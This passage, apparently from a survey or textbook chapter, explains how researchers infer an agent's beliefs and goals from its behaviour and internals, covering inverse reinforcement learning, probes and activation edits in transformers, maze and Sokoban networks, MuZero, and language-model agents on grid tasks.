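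Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of a person, with all their biases, is more complex than empty descriptions that merely fit the behaviour. Finding a short pair of beliefs and utilities that explains an agent's behaviour therefore doesn't show that the pair is correct.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct description of human beings was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, which has no agreed definition. But a language that favoured the correct description would have the answer built into it, and they conclude that the observer has to bring in some such assumption from outside. They call these assumptions normative, and note that people must already share some of them, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

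### Finding beliefs when the goals are known

An observer who can set an agent's goals can learn a great deal about how the agent's environment works by watching its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved this in *General agents contain world models* for environments where the number of states is finite, the agent can see and reach every state, and the probabilities of moving between states stay constant.

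The agent receives goals as instructions, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ with

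|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 30% of the time. The observer tells the robot to make ten attempts and to achieve one of two results, either at most k openings or more than k. The robot has to commit itself with its first action, for example by pushing for the first option and waving for the second. The observer then raises k from zero:

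| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | More than k |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | More than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | At most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

A perfect robot switches at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability at 3/10. If δ is 0.4, the robot may switch at k = 2, because a 38% chance is more than 0.6 times the best available chance of 62%. The observer would then estimate the probability at 2/10.

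A goal with ten attempts has depth 21, because each attempt has two sub-goals and the first action counts as another. For a perfect robot, the theorem limits the error in the estimated probability to 0.145 with ten attempts and 0.046 with a hundred. With a hundred attempts, the error would stay within 0.145 even if the robot achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, and agents with longer records learned to handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the average error of the recovered probabilities was still low. It fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the goal depth. In this small environment, the procedure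 worked even though the agents only did well on average.

The theorem reveals little about rare events, because an agent can perform well without knowing whether something happens once in a thousand attempts or once in ten thousand. It also does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect policy for such an agent does not usefully narrow down the probabilities. For example, to open the door with a single action, the robot only needs to know which action is most likely to work.

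The procedure recovers the real environment, which may differ from what the agent believes it to be. The agent's competence connects the two, since a robot with badly wrong beliefs would fail at too many goals. Richens and colleagues also give a version for beliefs, in which the observer assumes that the agent has a model of the world and does nearly as well as possible by that model's standards. The same procedure then recovers the agent's model, whether or not the model is accurate.

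Both versions require the observer to know what the agent wants. Suppose the robot also dislikes waving as much as a 30-point drop in its chance of success. At k = 2, choosing "more than k" is then worth 62 − 30 = 32 points, compared with 38 for "at most k", so the robot switches early. An observer who did not know this would conclude that the robot gave the door a 20% chance of opening.

Changing an agent's environment can help reveal its beliefs, as changing its goal can. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent that chooses between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. Suppose treatment A cures everyone who has the condition and treatment B cures half of all patients. The experimenter controls how common the condition is and tells the agent. If the agent wants to cure as many patients as possible and switches from B to A when 37.5% of them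 have the condition, it must expect A to cure 20% of the others, because that is the rate at which A also cures half of all patients (0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5). An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt extends this method to recover a model of which variables cause which. Levine adds that recovering both goals and world model from behaviour requires further assumptions.

### Finding goals when the world model is known

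In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer assumes that the agent knows how the environment works and infers its reward function from its behaviour. Even with that assumption, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a constant reward makes every policy optimal. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the problem remains for agents that choose somewhat randomly but favour better actions, even if the observer knows their policy exactly.

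The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the rewards that nobody can tell apart in that setting. For any function h of the state, the reward

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ_s′ h(s′) P(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

leads to the same behaviour as r, where β is the discount factor. Suppose h is 10 for a certain town and 0 everywhere else, and β is 0.9. A traveller then gets an extra 9 for taking the road to the town and pays 10 on the next move, when she leaves it. From where she started, the payment is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel and her plans stay the same. An observer cannot tell whether she enjoys the road and dislikes the town or is indifferent to both.

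A second environment can break this tie. If a landslide leaves the road reaching the town only half the time, the expected payment falls to 4.5, but a traveller who enjoyed the road would still get her 9. According to the survey, rewards are identifiable up to a constant if the observer sees the agent in two environments that differ enough. Collecting such data takes a lot of work, so in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments that would most reduce their uncertainty about the reward.

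Observing an agent in more environments does not help identify its preferences if the observer is wrong about what it believes in each one. Suppose a commuter takes a road that gets her home in 30 minutes, although a bridge would get her home in 20. An observer who assumes she knows the bridge is always open must conclude that she would accept at least 10 extra minutes of travel to avoid it. But perhaps she thinks the bridge is closed half the time and that a closure would add 30 minutes to her trip. She would then expect the bridge route to take 35 minutes, so she could prefer the road without disliking the bridge.

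Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. According to the survey, if this assumption is false, the inferred rewards can fit the behaviour perfectly and still be wrong, and predictions based on them can be wrong too. In the example, a "bridge open" sign would change the commuter's route, but the observer would predict no change.

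### Predicting an agent in a changed environment

An agent may have accurate beliefs about everything it has experienced and still be unpredictable in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume the observer can see what an AI system is trying to maximize. They also assume the system is grounded, meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was trained.

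Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The observer has these data from training:

| Patients | Share of patients | Success of treatment 0 | Success of treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Unhealthy blood pressure | 60% | 33% | 33% |

A hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. The observer cannot know which treatment the AI will choose for them, even though treatment 1 never failed in patients whose blood pressure was healthy. Those patients may differ from the rest in other ways, and the AI never saw what happens when a drug corrects someone's blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree on everything in the table. In one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients on the drug and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 1 works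 for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has learned, and the observer cannot know that.

The data still limit the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 to between −40 and +80 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can rule out a decision exactly when some alternative beats it in every model that fits the data. Here, that depends on w, the share of patients in training who already had healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 must work for at least w of all patients on the drug, and treatment 0 can work for at most 0.5w + (1 − w). When w is above two thirds, the first number is larger, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

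In this example, the AI's goal is known but some of its beliefs are not. The data cannot reveal those beliefs because nothing in training depended on them. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone also cannot reveal whether an AI considers its decisions fair or harmful.

### Estimating both at once

In many experiments the observer has some information about both beliefs and goals but is certain of neither. Daunizeau and colleagues developed their method for such cases. It combines two models of the person in the experiment:

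- The perceptual model contains the person's assumptions about how hidden facts produce what they see and hear. Bayes' rule turns these assumptions and the evidence into a belief.
- The response model takes that belief and a loss function, and predicts what the person will do, with some random error.

The experimenter uses the known stimuli and responses to fit the unknown numbers in both models together. If each model has several candidates, the experimenter can compare every combination by how well it predicts the responses, with a penalty for complexity.

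A long record of learning can separate the two, because evidence changes beliefs while the loss function stays the same. Suppose two volunteers, Vera and Hugo, see a series of pictures, each a house or a face, and may bet that the next one will be a house. Vera starts out undecided and bets only if she is at least 80% sure. Hugo expects few houses but bets once he is 50% sure. After h houses and f faces, their probabilities for another house are

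Vera: (1 + h) ÷ (2 + h + f)

Hugo: (1 + h) ÷ (5 + h + f).

If the first three pictures are houses, Vera reaches 4/5 and Hugo reaches 4/8, and both start betting then. If one of the early pictures is a face, Vera waits until she has seen seven houses, but Hugo needs only four. They differ because accumulating evidence reduces Hugo's pessimism but doesn't change Vera's caution.

This works only because the fitted models rule out a state-dependent utility like Mr. Smith's. Daunizeau and colleagues accept that the general problem has no unique solution, and they get a unique estimate by assigning prior probabilities to the unknown numbers. When the data are weak, the estimate may therefore reflect the experimenter's expectations more than the volunteer's.

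Another approach is to find a task in which the goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites research on professional tennis players, who presumably want to win, so where they serve at each score reveals how they think serve direction affects their chances.

The beliefs inferred from such a task can then help identify the agent's goals in another task. Suppose the commuter cares only about speed on workdays, and roadworks keep changing how long the road takes. She switches to the bridge when the road takes more than 35 minutes, which shows that she expects the bridge to take 35. On Sundays she switches when the road takes more than 32 minutes, so the view from the bridge must be worth 3 minutes to her. An observer who assumed she knew that the bridge was always open and therefore took 20 minutes would have concluded from the same Sundays that she would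 give up 12 minutes to avoid the bridge.

The calculation requires her to have the same beliefs about the bridge on both days. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also relies on a shared environment, but uses it to find many reward functions instead of beliefs. Its tasks have the same states, actions and transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. The theory assumes that the observer knows those probabilities, so having them in common across tasks does not by itself reveal an agent's mistaken beliefs.

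Researchers can instead start from tasks in which people's beliefs are probably accurate. *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* reports that people's expectations matched the actual distribution of stimuli in most of the tasks it examined. But two of Straub and Rothkopf's volunteers apparently had false beliefs, so accuracy in one task doesn't guarantee accuracy in another.

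A task with a known goal also helps with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. If we know that the commuter wants to get home quickly on workdays, and she takes the faster route whenever she knows both travel times, then she is not planning backwards on those days by choosing whatever serves her goals worst. Her Sunday choices then reveal what she likes, provided that she plans the same way on Sundays. Her behaviour cannot confirm this, because someone who hated the view and planned backwards only on Sundays would take the same routes.

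## What counts as finding a belief or a goal inside a trained network

Researchers studying an artificial neural network have evidence besides its behaviour, because they can read every number inside it and change any of them while it runs. But the numbers have no labels, and some philosophers have argued that certain networks contain nothing we could call a belief.

### An argument that some networks have no beliefs

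Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, start from the everyday idea of a belief. On this idea, people can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs can also have separate effects. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either fact would show that the butler is lying, and we assume that Clouseau's reasoning used a particular one. Desires can have separate effects too. Alice may want both to send some e-mail and to talk to her assistant, but perhaps only one of these desires led her to go to the office today.

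Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network to classify 16 statements as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It had 16 input units to encode the statement, four hidden units, and one output unit. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalized to statements outside its training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

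Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, whereas they would have differed by only one entry if networks stored statements as a list. Every answer depends on many of the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between its units), and each weight contributes to many answers. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's record that dogs have fur played a part in some other answer. They argue that if human memory works the same way, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense, but they do not claim that it does. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from such networks to the conclusion that beliefs do not exist.

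However, the differences between the two networks are weak evidence, because two controllers for the water tank can also differ in every stored number and still be the same controller in different coordinates. Ramsey and colleagues accept that a network might store statements separately in a way that nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who understood the system could still delete only that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues admit that finding such a hidden code in a network would seriously undermine their argument, and they leave it to their critics to find one.

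Some critics suggested looking for beliefs in the activations, the units' values while the network processes an input. Each statement produces its own pattern across the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas an activation pattern disappears with the next input. A network also has only one pattern at a time. Its tendency to produce a certain pattern lasts, but they see no way for one such tendency to be active while the others are idle.

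This reply works better for general knowledge than for beliefs about the current situation. A belief about which door hides the tiger should change with every growl, so activations are a sensible place to look for it. A single activation pattern can carry several quantities, just as a point on a map has both a latitude and a longitude. Experiments can show whether a trained network arranges its activations this way.

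### Four tests

Suppose a researcher suspects that a network playing the tiger game has a variable for the probability that the tiger is on the left. The evidence could pass up to four tests, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Reading: a probe, which is a small classifier or regression trained on the network's activations, can recover the probability.
- Use: the network's choices depend on the activations that the probe reads.
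- Right effect: changing only this variable changes the network's behaviour as a change of belief should. For example, raising it from 3% to 97% makes the network open the right-hand door instead of the left.
- Independence: the change also works in new situations and leaves the network's preferences alone. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises, the edited network still becomes more cautious.

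A goal has to pass the same tests, with the roles of belief and goal reversed. Strengthening the network's aversion to tigers should make it listen longer without changing where it expects the tiger to be.

A probe can succeed even if the network never computes the probability, because the probe may calculate it from other information in the network, such as by counting the growls in a stored record. Researchers therefore compare their probes with others that are given only the raw input or trained on shuffled answers. The use test is also easy to pass, since damaging almost any active part of a network will change its behaviour.

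The marker in the five-row table passes the first three tests but fails the independence test, because the rows that track the tiger also determine how much risk the player takes.

### Beliefs in networks trained to predict

Most of the evidence about beliefs comes from transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They are trained to predict the next token (a word, part of a word or other symbol). In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether such a network also learns to track the hidden process that produces the tokens.

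One of their illustrations is a sequence that repeats a simple cycle: a 0, then a 1, then a random digit. Suppose a reader knows the rule but starts at an unknown point in the cycle. Two short histories then lead to the same prediction for the next digit but to different beliefs:

| Digits seen so far | What the reader believes about the next digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 | Chance that the one after it is 0 |
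|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | It is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | It is the random digit | 50% | 100% |

A network that represented only its next prediction would treat these histories as the same. A network that represented its belief state would not.

For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three hidden states. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. For this process, the points form a fractal. Histories that lead to nearby points must also lead to similar predictions about the future, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the tokens alone and recorded the 64 activations at its last layer for every input. They used linear regression to look for the beliefs in these activations,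 and found a flat two-dimensional slice that contained the same fractal. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

In another process, many of the 36 possible belief states led to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network therefore represented more than its next-token prediction. The beliefs were spread across several layers, and the last layer alone did not contain them.

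*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) later reported the same arrangement of beliefs in networks with and without recurrence. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) added that a transformer's belief updates differ from the ideal because of its attention mechanism, which combines information from different positions in the text.

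These results pass the reading test. To test for the right effect, researchers have to replace one belief with another. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beliefs in feedback*, using a transformer that sees only the sequence of actions of two simulated agents responding to each other, not the agents' hidden states. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992, and the two beliefs occupied separate parts of the activations.

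Ehrlich and colleagues then overwrote the transformer's belief about one agent with the belief it would have formed from a different history. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's unedited predictions and the correct predictions for the new combination of beliefs. Blending the old and new beliefs produced intermediate predictions.

This is close to what Ramsey and colleagues thought such networks lacked, because one pattern of activation holds two beliefs and a researcher can change either without changing the other. Separate beliefs also take less space to store. If one agent can be in 3 states and the other in 6, a joint belief about both needs 17 independent numbers, but two separate beliefs need only 2 + 5 = 7. However, Ehrlich and colleagues could steer the network's beliefs effectively for some of the processes they tried, but not all, and merging some of the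 symbols in a sequence could destroy the separation.

Language models also represent belief states for processes they were not trained on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The models had to work out each process from its sequence. Probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process.

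Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief. Edits in the last third of a model's layers usually moved its predictions to those the new belief implied, but inserting an unrelated belief did not.

These edits may have worked only because they also changed whatever in the activations represents the next prediction, since the correct next prediction is a simple function of the belief. In the example of the repeating cycle, a better test would swap the belief after "1, 0" for the belief after "0, 1". The prediction for the next digit should stay at 50%, and the prediction for the digit after it should change. Balcells and colleagues made edits that preserve the next prediction in this way and could still detect the new belief in later layers, but they could not establish whether it affected predictions beyond the next token.

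None of these experiments can show that beliefs are separate from preferences. The transformers predict what comes next but have no preferences about it, so the experiments cannot test whether editing a belief leaves a preference unchanged.

### What an agent trained for reward keeps track of

An agent that learns from rewards may track only the facts that affect its rewards. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate how much reward each action would eventually bring. In one task, the agent walks down a long corridor to a junction, where a treasure lies either up or down. The agent gets a clue to the direction at the start and has to remember it.

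Lambrechts and colleagues measured how many bits of information a network's memory contained about the correct belief state. In a corridor of length 50, the agent could be in any of 102 combinations of position and layout, so a perfect record of its situation contains log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The networks that learned the best policy reached up to about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

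They then added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of these too. During training, the agent's memory came to contain more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agent had learned the best policy.

Training therefore made the networks more like a controller that ignores the colour of the water in the tank. The reward affects which facts the network tracks, even if its beliefs about those facts follow the evidence. If someone later gave the agent a goal that depended on the drifting variables, its memory would lack some of the information it needed.

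The filtering was incomplete. With four irrelevant variables in the corridor task, the memory still contained more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more information about them to store. These measurements also pass only the reading test, since they detect information in any form, however scrambled, and do not show what the network does with it.

### Cheese in a maze

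Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made the best-known attempt to find a goal inside a network, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. A simple statistical model correctly predicted which it would do in 82.4% of mazes, using only the distances between the cheese, the corner and the square where the two routes divided. Always predicting "cheese" would have been right in 71.4%.

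A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues saw that 11 of these channels were most active where the cheese was. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations in those channels with activations from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

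The researchers could also redirect the network by editing its activations. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value, in a single channel, often made the network go to the corresponding part of the maze instead of the real cheese. The average probability (a geometric mean) of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

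The channels therefore pass the reading and use tests. Whether they pass the test of right effect depends on what they are supposed to represent. Mini and colleagues say they represent a goal, but a network that wanted cheese and falsely believed the cheese was in the lower left of the maze would also go there.

Another of their experiments supports the belief interpretation. They calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, whereas subtracting a desire for cheese should have worked wherever the cheese was. In most of the mazes they show, the network also behaved exactly as it would have without the cheese. Mini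 and colleagues suggest that the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting cheese at the original position.

Adding the vector did not change how strongly the network pursued the cheese. We would also expect this if the vector encoded a belief, since a second signal that the cheese is present adds no information once the network has detected it. A stronger desire should have made the network go to the cheese instead of the corner more often. But this evidence is weaker, because there may be a limit to how much these activations can influence the network.

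The ambiguity remains because the network has only one use for the cheese's location. A network with two tasks would be more informative. Suppose we trained one to fetch the cheese when a light was green and to keep away from it when the light was red. The cheese is at A, and we edit the network's activations to point to B:

| What the edit changes | Green light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Goes to A | Keeps away from A |
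| The belief about where the cheese is | Goes to B | Keeps away from B |
| The goal, which is now to reach B | Goes to B | Goes to B |

The original network was never in the red-light situation, so the last two rows are the same for it. In a network that only fetches cheese, "the cheese is here" and "go here" have the same causes and the same effects, so there may be no fact about which one a channel represents, as with the marker in the five-row table.

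Mini and colleagues also found a vector that drew the network towards the top-right corner, and they suggest that the network keeps track of how important it is to go there. They calculated the vector by comparing a maze with a version in which a path led to the corner, so it could instead represent a belief that the corner is accessible. When they added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, each had its usual effect. This is evidence that the network has two separate variables, but it doesn't show that one is a belief and the other a goal.

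### Plans in a box-pushing game

In 2025, two studies looked inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The networks learned by trial and error, without being given a model of the game.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board, and their predictions together formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait five moves before acting.

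They then tried to change the routes. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the squares of the short route as ones that the player or the box would never use. They also marked the first step of the long route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made similar edits using probes with random weights:

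| What the edit redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player, using trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player, using random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box, using trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box, using random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

So the network uses these activations, and changing them has the effect that changing a plan should have. But a plan is neither a belief nor a goal. The plan "I will never go down this street" could come from thinking the street is closed or from disliking it. A plan combines beliefs with preferences, as April's and Autumn's donations did, so even reading one perfectly would not tell us which beliefs and preferences led to it.

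Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how a similar network constructs its plans. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as "path channels" that store future moves. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step reduced the network's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3%.

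Editing the channels also changed individual moves. This worked 86.3% of the time for the channels that store the paths of boxes, and 99.7% of the time for a group that stores only the next action. The higher score is less informative about beliefs and goals, because an edit just before the output can change what a network does regardless of any beliefs or goals it has.

The network builds its paths from both ends, the boxes and the targets. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time in the direction of the push, so they encode how boxes move. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, which allows another path to replace it.

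This account suggests that the closest thing the network has to a preference for putting boxes on targets is in the weights that start paths at the targets. Eight channels mainly record where the targets are, but that is a belief about the level, not a preference. To make the network keep boxes away from targets, an engineer would have to change the weights that start the paths, but could perhaps keep the weights that describe how boxes move.

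One result gives this idea some support. When the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 grid, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 grids. The edit improved its planning in a new situation without changing its goal. However, the edit changed a general ability, not a particular belief. Giving the network a new goal while keeping its knowledge of the game the same would test independence more directly.

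### Models that predict only reward and value

Some agents have a separate part that engineers call a model of the world. The best-known is MuZero, which *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) credits with state-of-the-art results in chess, Go and Atari games. Before it acts, MuZero uses its model to simulate sequences of moves. Its design looks factored, with one component to predict what will happen and others to evaluate how good that will be and choose what to do.

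But the goal also shapes the model, through training. According to *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), MuZero learns its model by minimizing

Σ_k (policy error + value error + reward error),

where the sum runs over the next few imagined steps k. The policy error measures how badly the model predicts which moves the agent will favour. The value error does the same for the total future reward, and the reward error for the immediate reward. None of these terms requires the model to predict what the agent will see. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the part of the model that predicts the next state has no target of its own.

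The survey defines the standard that such a model has to meet. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if the two always agree about expected rewards plus future value. If the model already gets the rewards right, this means that

Σ_s′ P̂_π(s′ | s) V(s′) = Σ_s′ P_π(s′ | s) V(s′)

for every state s, every policy π in the set and every value function V in the set. P_π(s′ | s) is the real probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, P̂_π is the model's version, and V(s′) is the worth of being in s′.

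A model can meet this standard and still be wrong about what will happen. Suppose a robot opens a door that leads to a red room half the time and to a blue room the other half. The red room is worth 10 points and the blue room nothing. There is also a green room worth 5, which the door never leads to. A model that always predicts the green room gives the door the correct value:

| | Real value of the door | Value according to the model |
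|---|---|---|
| Old goal: red 10, blue 0, green 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New goal: red 10, blue 10, green 0 | 10 | 0 |

The model works perfectly for the old goal but is useless for the new one. A probe might find a clear prediction of the green room, and editing that prediction might change the robot's choices as a changed belief should. But the prediction is true only if read as a statement about how good the door is. Replacing the old rewards would not let the robot pursue the new goal with its existing knowledge, because it never had the knowledge that goal requires.

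A real model of this kind can also cover too few policies. Jinke He (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how much the agent can improve by planning. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its search favours the moves its current policy recommends, for which the model is more accurate. These tests varied the policy but not the goal. A new goal usually calls for moves that the old policy avoided, so it should lead the search to where the model is least reliable.

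Training on more goals would help. If the model of the door had to give the correct value for both goals in the table, it would have to assign zero probability to the green room and 50% to each of the other two. With three rooms, two sufficiently different goals are enough to determine all the probabilities. The theorem by Richens and colleagues about agents that can pursue many goals rests on a similar idea. An agent that has to succeed at many goals has much less room to be wrong about the world than an agent with only one, which can do without the facts that don't affect that goal.

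## Beliefs, values and actions in language-model agents

The networks that fetch cheese or push boxes each have a single task, which makes it hard to tell a belief from a goal inside them. Users can give a large language model many different tasks in words, and can also ask it how likely something is. Researchers can therefore change its instructions while keeping the facts the same, or compare the probability it reports with the decision it makes.

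### What researchers are looking for

A model may represent a war because it believes one has broken out or because it aims to start one. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argues that researchers who find the concept "war" in a network also need to know which attitude the system has to it. His long-term goal is a "thought log" that lists a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

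Existing methods can fill in some lines of such a log. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers edited a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as would be expected if its belief had changed. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers adds that the method currently finds beliefs but not goals.

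*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal representation of belief. The representation should be accurate, coherent (a claim and its negation should not both be rated likely), uniform across subjects, and used by the model when it acts. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a network to be roughly coherent, so coherence alone is weak evidence that a structure represents belief. Uniformity would let researchers use a probe trained on some subjects to read beliefs about others. None of the standards concerns preferences, so they leave open whether someone could change a belief without changing the model's preferences.

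### Judging actions by a decoded map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs that could explain an agent's mistakes. They asked gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, to move through grids of walls and open squares to a goal. The model received the whole grid as text before every move. The researchers then used probes on its activations to predict what was in each square, and they call the result a cognitive map.

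The decoded maps were imprecise, with the better kind of probe labelling about 70% of squares correctly and often marking several neighbouring squares as the agent's position. Arghal and colleagues took the most likely positions of the agent and the goal from each map and worked out the best moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was moving towards the goal using an inaccurate internal map.

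Two features of the results weaken this explanation. First, the real grid accounts for the model's moves better than the decoded map does, with about 87% of moves optimal on the real grid. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to picking a single position from an imprecise map, and the decoded maps did better when they allowed several candidate positions. But allowing more candidates also gives any move more chances to count as optimal. Second, a mistake can match the decoded map by chance. On an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead towards the goal, so a wrong move can easily be optimal on a slightly different map. The decoded map accounted for 88% of mistakes on fairly open grids but only 37% in mazes, where chance matches are less likely.

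The method also assumes that the model's goal is the one given in its instructions. In another experiment, the grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. That could mean it prefers to collect keys or believes this one will be useful, and its moves would be the same either way.

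### Dividing a mistake into two parts

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, estimated the model's values as well as its beliefs. They used the same model on a fixed 9 × 9 grid, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions over 200 runs and measured each decision twice, once before the model had reasoned, by making it choose a move immediately, and once after it had written out its reasoning.

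The measurement has three steps:

- Probes read the model's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together they give a probability q(s) for each possible state s.
- One-step inverse reinforcement learning assigns a value to every state. It chooses the values that make the model's actual moves most likely, on the assumption that the model tends to move to the neighbouring state it values most.
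- A formula combines the two to measure how much value the chosen move gives up.

Let g(s, b) be the value of the state that move b leads to from s, and let a be the move the model made. Its expected regret is

Σ_s q(s) [max_b g(s, b) − g(s, a)].

This is the sum of two parts. The belief-action gap is what the model loses by not making the best move for its estimated belief:

R = max_b Σ_s q(s) g(s, b) − Σ_s q(s) g(s, a).

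The value of perfect state information is what it would gain, on top of that, by learning exactly where it was:

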